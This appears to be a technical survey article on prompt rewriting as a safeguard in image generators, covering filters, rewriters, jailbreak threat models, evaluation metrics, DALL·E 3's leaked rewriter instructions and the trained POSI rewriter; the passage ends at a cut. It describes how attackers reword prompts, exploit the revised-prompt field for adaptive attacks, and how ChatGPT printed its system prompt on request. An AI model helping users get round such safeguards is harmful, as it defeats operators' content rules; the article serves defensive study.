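# Prompt rewriting as a safeguard in image generators, and how it withstands jailbreaks

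## Image generators, their safeguards and what counts as a jailbreak

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some generators, such as Stable Diffusion, can be downloaded for free. Others, such as Midjourney and OpenAI's image tools, run as hosted services. OpenAI says its users make 4 billion pictures a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). In many hosted services, a language model called the rewriter first turns the user's request into a new prompt, which the generator then uses. Prompt rewriting usually improves the picture. It also gives the operator a chance to remove content that the service forbids, such as sexual or gory scenes. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the system produces such content anyway.

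### From words to picture

A generator's text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The rest of the generator receives the request only as those numbers.

The picture itself begins as random noise. In the diffusion models that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, describe, the model estimates which part of the current image is noise, subtracts a little of it and repeats, typically for about 50 steps. The prompt enters at every step. The model makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

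$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,[\,\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t)\,]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $c_p$ is the encoded prompt, and $\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of the noise. The number $s$, usually no higher than 20, sets how strongly the prompt influences the image.

Newer generators such as FLUX-2-dev and Qwen-Image keep the stepwise scheme but process text and image together. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how patches of the half-finished image interact with the encoded words during denoising, so a word meant for one corner of the picture can affect the rest. Some recent models save time by taking far fewer steps, but this seems to make them less safe. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports that models with fewer steps produced more unsafe content.

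### Safeguards along the path

Operators can intervene before, during or after this process, and most large services do so at several points.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it works on | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by a chat model | Before generation, in services that users reach through a chatbot | The request and the conversation around it | Declines the request |
| Blocklist | Before generation | Single words and names | Refuses a prompt that contains a listed one |
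| Prompt classifier | Before generation | The prompt as a whole | Labels it allowed or not allowed |
| Rewriter | Before generation | The prompt as a whole | Replaces the wording and sends the result on |
| Steering during generation | During denoising | The encoded prompt and the unfinished image | Pushes the image away from unwanted content |
| Image classifier | After generation | The finished image | Withholds an image that it labels unsafe |

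A blocklist catches only exact matches, so a paraphrase defeats it. Text classifiers are meant to detect the prompt's meaning. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple classifier as part of a larger system. This classifier converts the prompt into numbers, measures its similarity to a set of unsafe reference phrases and flags it above a threshold. Steering instead changes the denoising formula. Schramowski and colleagues add another noise estimate, conditioned on a written list of unwanted subjects, and move the image away from it wherever the prompt would otherwise lead towards those subjects.

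In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran the same 6,432 risky prompts through an old version of Stable Diffusion with different filters attached. They generated two images per prompt and measured how often at least one showed the forbidden content. Without a filter, this rate averaged 79% across their 14 categories. A blocklist reduced it to 12% and a prompt classifier to 17%, while two image classifiers reduced it only to 66% and 51%. With all four filters together, it was 9%.

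These figures overstate how well the text checks work, because Zhang and colleagues built their own blocklist for these categories after finding existing ones too narrow, and edited every prompt to make its risky meaning plain. When they applied jailbreak methods to the prompts, the blocklist was weak against one kind of rewording and the prompt classifier against another. Even without an attack, protection varied by category. The prompt classifier hardly helped with company logos (63% of those prompts still succeeded, against 74% with no filter), and one of the image classifiers blocked most explicit pornography but let through nearly all scenes with weapons.

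### Filters and rewriters

Blocklists, classifiers and refusals by a chat model are all filters: each one returns a yes or a no. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) gives a formula for a service with one filter on the prompt and one on the image:

$$S(p) = \begin{cases} F(p) & \text{if } G_{pre}(p) = 1 \text{ and } G_{post}(F(p)) = 1 \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$F$ is the generator, $G_{pre}$ the check on the prompt $p$, and $G_{post}$ the check on the finished image. The user gets either the image that $F$ made from $p$ or nothing.

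A rewriter has no empty outcome. In slightly simplified form, the rule of Zhao and colleagues is

$$R(p) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the prompt seems safe} \\ \text{Rewrite}(p, c) & \text{if it shows a problem of type } c \end{cases}$$

A rewriter always passes some prompt to the generator, whatever the user types. Zhao and colleagues consider this the main advantage of the approach. When a request is mostly reasonable, the rewriter can remove the objectionable part so that the user still gets a picture instead of a refusal or a black square.

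The same property also causes most of the problems with rewriting. Unlike a filter, a rewriter can fail partially. It may remove one forbidden element and leave another, or tone down the wording of a scene without much changing what the generator draws. It may also spoil a harmless request, and because the user still receives a picture, they may never learn why it looks wrong.

Rewriting a prompt is also harder than filtering it. A filter only has to spot a bad request, but a rewriter has to produce text that the generator will turn into a harmless picture, and generators handle language crudely. Zhao and colleagues give the example "naked running is forbidden". A language model can treat this as a prohibition, but an image generator has no good way to depict a prohibition and may produce the naked runner. A rewritten prompt can therefore read as harmless and still fail. *DiSCO* (2026) describes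 rewriting as a lightweight safeguard that can be added to any generator, but notes that harmful content the generator learned in training can still appear when the prompt has been cleaned up.

### Who the attacker is

Most research on jailbreaks assumes an attacker with no special access. In Li and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can word prompts freely, as any user can, but cannot alter the model, its training data, the safety components or the rewriter. *Reading Between the Pixels* adds that the attacker sees only images or rejections and has a limited number of tries, but may use other language models to compose prompts. Researchers call this black-box access. White-box attackers, who can inspect the system's internals, appear mainly in stress tests. For instance, *Haste Makes Waste?* tests its defence mostly against attackers who control only the prompt, but also against attackers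 who have the text encoder or the full model weights.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. A user can have this knowledge without access to the system's internals, since someone who knows only that a rewriter changes prompts before they reach the generator can plan for it.

A prompt rewriter protects only where the operator controls every step from request to image. The black-box assumption therefore suits hosted services, but it overstates the protection of downloadable models, since whoever runs the program can leave the safeguards out. Stable Diffusion, for example, came with an image classifier that withheld unsafe images, but Schramowski and colleagues found that the website lexica.art generated images that this classifier would block, apparently without any restriction.

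Innocent prompts can also produce forbidden images. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a neutral two-word phrase about the human body and changed only the nationality, making 100 images for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. The bias came from the training data, where 90% of the 100 images closest to the Japanese version of the phrase were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. Typing that phrase is not a jailbreak attempt, and nothing in it would justify putting it on a blocklist. Safeguards have to handle both innocent prompts and attacks, but success with one is poor evidence of success with the other, because only attackers rephrase their requests after a refusal.

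### The I2P prompts

Much of the evidence on safeguards rests on I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a collection that Schramowski and colleagues released with their paper. It contains 4,703 prompts that real people had written for Stable Diffusion. The researchers searched lexica.art for 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, and kept the prompts behind up to 250 of the top results for each. The search matched keywords to images, so a prompt could enter the collection without containing any suspicious word.

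An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as toxic, yet two image classifiers judged 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion made from them to be inappropriate. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that suppressing "bad" words is not a reliable remedy. Their conclusion is sound, but both numbers need some care. One of the classifiers was too strict, and they estimate that false alarms account for roughly 9% of images. The 1.5% probably makes the prompts look more innocent than they are, because a toxicity scorer detects mainly abusive language. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) checked I2P against the word filter that Midjourney used at the time and found that it would have blocked 34% of the prompts. It also counted roughly 1,100 prompts that would have passed the filter and were at least 50% likely to produce an inappropriate image.

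I2P's prompts come from a service that did not filter requests, so their writers had no safeguard to get around and the prompts are not jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to measure how predictable the wording of several prompt sets was, and found I2P's far more garbled than their own. In their comparison, 32% of the images generated from I2P prompts were risky, against 74% for their own prompts. They suspect that older prompts such as I2P's often produce risky images through vagueness and chance. *PromptGuard* (2025) left out I2P's sexual prompts on the ground that their quality was relatively low. A good result on I2P is therefore some evidence that a safeguard handles ordinary careless or explicit use, but rather little evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

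### Measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards and yield the forbidden content. Studies differ on what counts as an attempt. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) requests three images for each prompt and counts the prompt as a success if at least one qualifies. Other studies count every image separately and report the share that are unsafe. The two measures can differ widely. If each image independently had a 5% chance of being unsafe, the share of unsafe images would be 5%, but about 14% of prompts would succeed within three tries.

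The judge that decides which images count as violations can matter even more. Kharlapenko and colleagues took the output of one run of an earlier attack method, which had succeeded on 73% of prompts according to its own judge, and rescored it with a judge they had calibrated against human labels. The rate fell to 6.7% of prompts, or 2.9% of images, so an attack success rate means little without its denominator and its judge. They describe judges by precision (the share of flagged images that really are violations) and recall (the share of real violations that the judge flags). For nudity in images from OpenAI's DALL·E 3, the widely used detector NudeNet had a precision of 0.67 but a recall of only 0.08, so it missed 92% of the violations. Their calibrated judge had the same precision and a recall of 0.70. People also disagreed about some images, and they agreed less about hate, self-harm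 and violence than about nudity.

A reported share of unsafe images may or may not include those that an image classifier blocked before they reached the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* separately lists safe images, blocked images and unsafe images that would have reached the user.

A false positive is a harmless prompt or image that a safeguard treats as forbidden, and a false negative is a forbidden one that it lets pass. These terms are clear for a filter but can be misleading for a rewriter. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of their system that rewrote every prompt, so it necessarily scored 0% false negatives and 100% false positives. Those rates don't show whether the rewritten prompts were harmless, which can only be judged from the images.

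Researchers also measure whether the picture still matches the request, mostly with the CLIP score. CLIP is a model that places texts and images in one numerical space, and *PromptGuard* defines the score as the average cosine similarity between the positions of a prompt and its image. Many papers report values between 20 and 30, which are evidently cosines multiplied by 100, since a cosine can't exceed 1. Schramowski and colleagues instead report a distance, for which lower is better.

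When a safeguard rewrites prompts, the meaning of the score depends on whether the image is compared with the user's original prompt or the rewritten one. The score against the original prompt should drop when the rewriter removes something the user wanted. Removing it is a loss if the request was harmless, but is the rewriter's whole purpose if the request was harmful. The score against the rewritten prompt can stay high even when the image has little to do with what the user asked for.

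## What the rewriting step does in DALL·E 3 and later services

OpenAI built prompt rewriting into DALL·E 3, the image generator it added to ChatGPT in October 2023. Users told ChatGPT what they wanted, and GPT-4, the language model behind it, wrote the prompts for the generator. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company tuned GPT-4 to fill in details when a request was vague.

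In *Now add a walrus* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison describes asking for a picture of a posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco Grand Prix. GPT-4 wrote four prompts, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image, each with scenery he had not mentioned. When he then typed "Add a walrus", GPT-4 wrote four complete new prompts with both animals. It must have worked from the whole conversation, since an image generator could have done little with those three words alone.

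### Names, brands and people

GPT-4 also applied OpenAI's content rules as it rewrote prompts. According to OpenAI, it removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and gave people specific attributes. OpenAI combined this step with refusals, blocklists and classifiers for text and images.

The system card has three before-and-after examples:

| The original prompt asked for | The rewritten prompt asked for |
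|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii | "A political leader" doing the same |
| LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby | "A professional basketball player" as the jockey |
| Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit | "A well-respected elderly black politician" in the suit |

In each case the rewriter removed the name and kept most of the rest. It even kept the Black Panther suit, although the costume belongs to a film franchise. OpenAI published these examples to show that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures whom the prompt did not name. Its testers also found that harmless words could stand in for forbidden ones in prompts about other subjects. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and an image classifier for public figures.

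The attributes had a different purpose, which was to make the people in images more varied. In images from the trial version, people were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI had GPT-4 add more varied descriptions when the user had not specified these traits. OpenAI calls this "grounding" the prompt. The generator did not always apply an attribute only to the right person. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian but did not give the ethnicity of the violinist beside him, the generator made her look Asian too. The word "African" did not have this effect. To control how a group looks, the rewriter therefore has to describe each person in it, which makes the prompt longer and leaves less of it to the user.

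### GPT-4's instructions

GPT-4's instructions became public within weeks, because ChatGPT would print them when users asked. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduces the text. OpenAI had not confirmed it, but The Decoder got the same text from different accounts and Willison extracted it himself, so it is probably genuine. The main rules for rewriting were:

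- Translate the request into English.
- If the request names an artist who worked within the last 100 years, replace the name with three adjectives, an artistic movement and a medium.
- State the descent and gender of each person.
- Replace any reference to a specific person with a generic description. Do this even if the name is misspelled or unfamiliar, or if the user has asked for the prompt to stay as it is.
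- Describe every part of the image in detail, in more than three sentences.

The rule on specific people also required GPT-4 to avoid titles that would identify the person, so a president became a "politician". OpenAI evidently knew that a description can identify someone just as a name can. The rule made an exception for names that would appear only as text in the image.

Some of the instructions conflicted. One rule required GPT-4 not to create images of public figures and to recommend other ideas instead, while another required it to swap the name "silently". A user who asked for a celebrity might therefore get an explanation or a picture of a stranger. GPT-4 also had to preserve the user's intent while adding several sentences of detail, which is hard when the request is short and exact. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* calls the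 arrangement "a stealth moderation system". That describes the rule on names fairly, but it fits the whole step less well because much of the rewriting had nothing to do with forbidden content.

### A second rewriting pass

Before launch, OpenAI tested a more thorough design in which a language model rewrote GPT-4's prompt a second time. The second model was either GPT-4 again or a fine-tuned (further trained) version of the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI tried both with two sets of instructions for the first pass: an untuned set and one that it had tuned. OpenAI gives these scores:

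| Instructions for the first pass | No second pass | Second pass by GPT-4 | Second pass by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 (the version at launch) | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Each score combines GPT-4's accuracy on several tasks that represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and OpenAI warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Tuning the instructions added 3.2 points. A second pass would have added another 11.3 points with GPT-4 or 13.1 with the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. OpenAI therefore launched with about a fifth of the improvement its best design offered. It explains the choice as a compromise between latency, performance and user experience. A second pass makes the user wait for another language model call on every request.

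The scores measure how the prompts described people, for instance whether they specified gender and race where OpenAI thought they should, so they are not evidence about jailbreaks. A second pass might also have caught names or forbidden subjects that the first one missed, but OpenAI's table includes no test of that. The decision suggests that delay is a strong reason against extra rewriting in a consumer product, and any stronger safeguard that needs more model calls will have the same problem.

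### Microsoft's version and the visible prompt

Microsoft offered DALL·E 3 to developers through its Azure cloud service. Its *What is prompt transformation?* describes a rewriting step that applies to every DALL·E 3 request by default. A language model rewrites the prompt under a system message about safety and quality. The safety instructions are meant to steer the generator away from studios' copyrighted characters, public figures, and sexual, hateful, violent or self-harm content. The quality instructions make prompts much longer. In Microsoft's example, a six-word request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline becomes an 86-word description with a setting sun, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier. The same request can produce a different description each time because the language model's output varies.

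Microsoft's content filter runs after the rewriter and before the generator. This order lets the filter check the text the generator will receive, including anything the rewriter has added. But a filter that receives only the rewritten text can't check the user's original wording. If the rewriter has replaced a forbidden term with a tactful description, the filter may find nothing wrong, even though the generator can still draw the forbidden subject. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's classifiers instead checked the messages between the user and the chat model.

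Azure returns the rewritten prompt with the image, in a field called `revised_prompt`. In 2023, ChatGPT users could also read the rewritten prompt by clicking on an image. An honest user whose picture looks wrong can therefore check whether the rewriter changed the request or the generator failed to follow it, and then rephrase.

Attackers can use the `revised_prompt` field for the same purpose. Black-box attackers are usually assumed to see only images and rejections, but this field also shows them what the rewriter removed and kept. They can then tell whether an attempt failed because of the rewriter or at a later stage, which makes adaptive attacks easier to design.

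OpenAI discloses less about its filters. According to its developer guide, *Image generation*, the error message for a request blocked by moderation may give the stage (input or output) and a broad category such as violence, but not the internal labels or scores. A detailed score would help attackers adjust their prompts to stay just under the threshold. Hiding the rewritten prompt would probably achieve less, since attackers can still learn a good deal from the images, and it would deprive honest users of their only explanation. Neither company's documentation covers how much the rewritten-prompt field helps attackers.

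### Harm to honest requests

OpenAI acknowledges that automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and go against the user's preferences. In early versions, GPT-4 often specified too much about people. In one example from the system card, a scene about tiny potato kings in a kingdom of potatoes, GPT-4 added a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles to the crowd of potato citizens.

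Smaller additions can also have side effects. When OpenAI added the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the generator changed the blurred background as well as the man. Such examples show what can go wrong, but not how much rewriting worsens results for users on average.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured that cost for one kind of task. In December 2023 they ran an online experiment in which each participant saw one of 15 target images and tried to reproduce it, writing at least ten prompts within 25 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three systems:

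- DALL·E 2, which did not rewrite prompts
- DALL·E 3 with GPT-4's usual rewriting
- DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged

Participants did not know which system they were using or that it might rewrite their prompts. The analysis covers 1,893 people (The Decoder reported 1,891) and 18,560 prompts. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and used CLIP to measure how similar they were to the target image. Because they compared images with images, they did not have to choose which prompt to use for a CLIP score.

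People using DALL·E 3 with the instruction against rewriting scored on average 0.0164 higher than people using DALL·E 2, a modest advantage of about 0.19 standard deviations. With the usual rewriting, the advantage was only 0.0069. Rewriting therefore removed 58% of the benefit of the newer model, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. The 58% is a share of that benefit, so The Decoder's summary of the experiment is wrong to say that the images became 58% worse.

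Jahani and colleagues also ran people's DALL·E 2 prompts on DALL·E 3, with the instruction against rewriting. These scored 0.0084 higher than on DALL·E 2. On this measure, people did no better with DALL·E 3 and a rewriter than they would have by reusing prompts meant for the older model. To find out why, the researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed what the participant meant.

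The task was hard for a rewriter because people copying a particular picture want exactly what they describe, and every invented detail is likely to count against them. Someone who types three words and hopes for an attractive picture may well prefer the longer prompt, but the experiment did not measure which images people liked. The researchers say the result does not mean that automated prompting is counterproductive in general.

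The 58% figure may also be too low for this task, because GPT-4 still rewrote some prompts in the comparison group, where it was instructed not to, though less often and less heavily.

The experiment does not separate rewriting for quality from rewriting for safety. The targets were ordinary pictures from marketing, graphic design and architectural photography, with little in them that the content rules forbid, so most of the loss probably came from the added detail. If so, an operator could avoid much of it by adding less detail while still removing forbidden content.

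### OpenAI's services after DALL·E 3

OpenAI removed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its API on May 12, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. ChatGPT kept a separate DALL·E tool after that, but Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reported that OpenAI would retire it at the end of that August.

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced a successor to DALL·E 3, image generation with its GPT-4o model. DALL·E 3 was a separate diffusion model that received a finished prompt from outside. OpenAI (2025) describes the new generator as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT. An autoregressive model produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. A generator inside the chat model might seem to need no rewriter.

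OpenAI's image generation tool still rewrites prompts. In its developer guide, OpenAI says that the main language model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance" and returns the new text in `revised_prompt`, the same field name that Azure used. The guide's sample request is for a cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf", which leaves it unclear who has the scarf. The sample revision resolves this by giving the scarf to the otter, but it also adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a "heartwarming style". This kind of embellishment hurt participants' results in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues.

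Developers can also send a prompt directly to an image model, without choosing a language model. OpenAI's technical reference for this route lists a `revised_prompt` field in the response, but this is weak evidence that anything rewrites the prompt. If nothing does, any content rules in the rewriter protect only the conversational route, and the direct route depends on OpenAI's filters. OpenAI says it filters all prompts and generated images, though developers can choose a less restrictive setting.

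OpenAI's safety documents now emphasise filters. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) summarises the protections for ChatGPT Images 2.0, known to developers as GPT-Image-2, as text classifiers that block requests, image classifiers that block uploaded pictures, and a final check on the generated image. The chat model can also refuse a request before any of these run. The summary omits rewriting, which OpenAI had listed as a safeguard for DALL·E 3. OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, keeps the same foundations and adds further safeguards, and the launch announcement mentions "checks on prompts and images".

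OpenAI may still use the rewriter as a safeguard. A chat model that composes the prompt may also tone down the user's request, whether or not OpenAI counts that as a separate layer. But there is little reason to assume that the 2023 rules still apply, or that a test of DALL·E 3's rewriter describes the current one.

The step between request and picture has also become more elaborate in ChatGPT Images 2.0, which has a thinking mode that, according to OpenAI, can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before producing the final image. Some of the picture's content may then come from a web page or the model's own reasoning, and a safeguard that examines only the user's wording would miss it.

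Attack results for a named service can be out of date within a year because providers replace models quickly. OpenAI, for example, plans to shut down GPT-Image-2 on February 10, 2027, less than ten months after its release, and recommends two GPT-Image-2.6 models as replacements.

### Open models with a rewriter

Rewriters are common among downloadable models too. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the Boogu Team's report on one such model, lists FLUX, Qwen-Image, Z-Image and Hunyuan-Image among the projects that have added a language model to rewrite requests. The team complains that many rewriters write too much and invent details, which departs from what the user meant and makes generation more expensive.

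The team's own rewriter is supposed to be "a translator, not an enhancer". It should leave clear prompts essentially unchanged and step in when a request is vague or needs some reasoning, such as one for an animal that lays eggs and produces milk. In principle, such a rewriter "can only help and never hurt". This is a design goal, and a language model can still misjudge which prompts are clear. But the design addresses the fault that Jahani and colleagues found in DALL·E 3.

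The team's tests also provide some evidence for rewriting. On the Qwen-Image-Bench benchmark, with English prompts, the model scored 53.7 overall with prompt enhancement and 51.0 without it. The score for alignment with the prompt rose from 52.6 to 55.6, and the creativity score from 47.5 to 56.2. The developer was testing its own model, but the results fit the idea that rewriting helps when there is no exact picture to reproduce.

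Each generator learns from captions in a particular style, and *Boogu-Image-0.1* warns that a rewriter made for one generator may worsen the output of another. An operator who moves a rewriter to a new generator should therefore test it again.

The Boogu Team also wants its rewriter to serve as an "interpretable first line of content moderation", which recognises unsafe requests and cleans them up before the generator receives them. The team evaluated separate sets of instructions for counting, text, unsafe content and other areas by comparing images in pairs. With both kinds of tie combined, its advantage score is

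$$S_{adv} = \frac{N_{win} + N_{tie}}{N_{lose} + N_{tie}}$$

where $N_{win}$, $N_{lose}$ and $N_{tie}$ are the numbers of comparisons that the new version won, lost and tied against the baseline. A score above 1 means that it did better. For unsafe content the score was below 1, which the team attributes to the deliberate cleaning of prompts: the image no longer shows everything the user literally asked for. That is a plausible explanation, but a rewriter that merely spoiled pictures could get the same score. To judge the moderation, one would need to know how many unsafe images remained.

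Moderation can also conflict with the rule about leaving clear prompts alone. A request for forbidden content can be clear and detailed, and a rewriter that followed only this rule would pass it on unchanged. To moderate as well, the rewriter has to check separately whether the request is allowed, and depart from the user's meaning when it is not.

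## Training a language model to rewrite unsafe prompts

OpenAI and Microsoft gave a general-purpose language model written rules for rewriting prompts. Another approach is to train a model for the job and judge its rewrites by the images they produce. *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, called POSI. It turns a "toxic" prompt, one likely to produce an inappropriate image, into a "clean" one that keeps the acceptable part of the request. The rewriter is a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA. Wu and colleagues ran most of their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, all released in 2022, so most of their results come from generators much older than those in use now.

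### Learning from paired prompts

The training started with pairs of toxic and clean prompts. No public collection of such pairs existed, so Wu and colleagues made one from I2P. They wrote a few clean versions by hand and gave them as examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of OpenAI's cheaper language models, which rewrote 3,561 I2P prompts. They told it to change only the words with a negative effect. In one of the examples, a bad apple on a white table becomes a normal apple on a white table.

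Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA to reproduce the clean prompt $x'$ when given the toxic prompt $x$. Formally, they minimised

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\left[\log p_\theta(x' \mid x)\right]$$

where $p_\theta(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the clean prompt.

This stage teaches the model to imitate GPT-3.5's rewriting of unsafe prompts. GPT-3.5 had no information about the images its rewritten prompts would produce, and according to Wu and colleagues, those prompts still often led to inappropriate images.

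The pairs also change every prompt, so they give the model no examples of leaving a harmless one alone. This may partly explain why POSI makes ordinary pictures slightly worse. *PromptGuard*, which presents a competing safeguard, tested POSI on harmless photo captions and found that the average CLIP score fell from 26.5 to 25.0. The average time per image rose from 1.4 to 6.2 seconds because of the extra language model. Zhao and colleagues' system avoids some of this delay by rewriting only the prompts it flags as risky.

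### Rewarding safe and faithful images

In the next stage, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favor outputs that earn a high reward. The language model rewrote each of 842 further I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 made ten images from each rewrite, and two other models scored the images. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the training algorithm, limits how much the language model changes in each update. It needs only the scores, so it works without access to the image generator's internals.

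The safety score comes from Q16, a classifier that estimates the probability that an image is inappropriate. For the images $i_{x'}$ made from a rewrite, it is

$$S_{\text{safe}}(x') = \mathbb{E}\left[5 - 5 f_{\text{Q16}}(i_{x'})\right]$$

This is 5 when Q16 is sure that the images are fine and 0 when it is sure that they are not. The closeness score is the CLIP similarity between the images and the user's original prompt, with a ceiling:

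$$S_{\text{close}}(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\left[\min(0.31,\ f_{\text{CLIP}}(x, i_{x'}))\right]$$

The full reward adds the two and subtracts a penalty:

$$R(x, x') = S_{\text{safe}}(x') + S_{\text{close}}(x, x') - \beta\,\frac{\pi_\phi(x' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(x' \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and $\beta$ is 0.02. The penalty grows when the new model gives a high probability to a rewrite that had a low probability under the old one. Without it, training might produce meaningless prompts that happen to score well.

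The reward has no explicit weight between safety and closeness, but their different scales make safety count for more. Closeness can add at most 0.31 points, and a drop of 6.2 percentage points in Q16's estimate adds the same amount. Ignoring the penalty, a rewrite that lost all resemblance to the request would therefore score higher than a perfectly faithful one if Q16's estimate for its images were more than 6.2 percentage points lower.

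Wu and colleagues chose the factor of 5 to keep the reward from oscillating during training, not to reflect how much fidelity mattered. They added the ceiling because rewarding very high closeness made training unstable and left more inappropriate images. The imitation stage, the penalty and the short training run of 52 updates probably do more than the closeness score to keep POSI's rewrites near the request.

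### A worked example

Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, use a similar reward with an explicit weight, though their rewriter also looks at the image. With $w$ as the weight, the trade-off is

$$R = S_{\text{safe}} + w \, S_{\text{close}}$$

The following example is invented, and both scores run from 0 to 1. A user asks for a gory medieval battle, and the rewriter has two candidates:

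| Candidate rewrite | Safety | Closeness | Reward at $w = 0.2$ | Reward at $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: knights clash on a muddy field, seen from far away | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.94 | **1.50** |
| B: knights parade across a meadow at a festival | 0.95 | 0.40 | **1.03** | 1.35 |

The parade scores 0.15 higher on safety and the distant battle scores 0.30 higher on closeness to the request, so the two tie at $w = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5$. The user gets the parade if the weight is lower than that and the distant battle if it is higher. The scores don't determine the right weight, and a service for children would reasonably choose a different one from a service for historical illustrators.

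Dividing POSI's reward by 5 gives this formula with $w = 0.2$, except for the penalty and the ceiling. Several of POSI's published rewrites resemble the parade. A grizzly bear with a mounted minigun became a gentle bear with a mounted toy, and an armed robbery watched by a shop's cat became a friendly interaction with the cat.

POSI uses the reward only during training and afterwards writes a single version of each prompt. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) describes a procedure closer to the example, in which an instructed language model writes several safe versions, scores each for safety and closeness to the user's intent, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Similar rewards have since been used outside rewriting. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) combines safety, image quality and CLIP closeness to train a model that steers the generator directly.

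### Results on Stable Diffusion

Wu and colleagues tested POSI on 300 I2P prompts held out from training, with ten images per prompt. They counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. Because Q16 had also supplied the reward, they repeated the count with the separate Multi-Headed Safety Classifier (MHSC). The table gives the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images counted as inappropriate.

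| Category | Q16 or NudeNet: no rewriting | Q16 or NudeNet: imitation only | Q16 or NudeNet: full POSI | MHSC: no rewriting | MHSC: full POSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 63 | 50 | 26 | 48 | 19 |
| Harassment | 43 | 35 | 29 | 11 | 7 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 37 | 24 | 21 | 11 |
| Illegal activity | 40 | 35 | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Shocking | 60 | 46 | 29 | 26 | 11 |
| Violence | 43 | 27 | 17 | 27 | 20 |
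| All | 49 | 38 | 24 | 25 | 13 |

POSI roughly halved the share of inappropriate images by both measures, and reinforcement learning contributed more than half of the improvement on the first. On 30 prompts written to elicit such images from Stable Diffusion, the share fell from 72% to 26%. The absolute levels are less certain because Wu and colleagues set NudeNet to flag exposed armpits and bellies, so some of the images counted as inappropriate in the first three columns were probably harmless.

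The rewriter was trained only on images from version 1.4, but it also reduced the share on later versions, from 45% to 25% on version 2.0 and from 43% to 23% on version 2.1.

When Wu and colleagues added POSI to the strongest setting of Schramowski and colleagues' steering method, the share of inappropriate images on version 1.4 fell from 18% to 11% as measured by Q16 and NudeNet, but only from 13% to 12% as measured by MHSC. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from POSI's training on Q16's score.

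Wu and colleagues measured fidelity with BLIP, another model that compares images with text. Adding POSI to methods that steer the generator lowered the images' similarity to the original prompts by 12% on average. The researchers call this drop marginal, but also say that safety and consistency with the request are "inherently conflicting".

They also wrote 20 prompts that both DALL·E 3 and Midjourney rejected. After POSI rewrote them, DALL·E 3 produced images for 18 and Midjourney for 19. This is useful to someone whose request was refused, but the count alone is weak evidence of safety, since a successful jailbreak also gets a rejected prompt accepted. The only evidence that the new images were milder is a handful of examples from each service.

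### Instructing a general model instead

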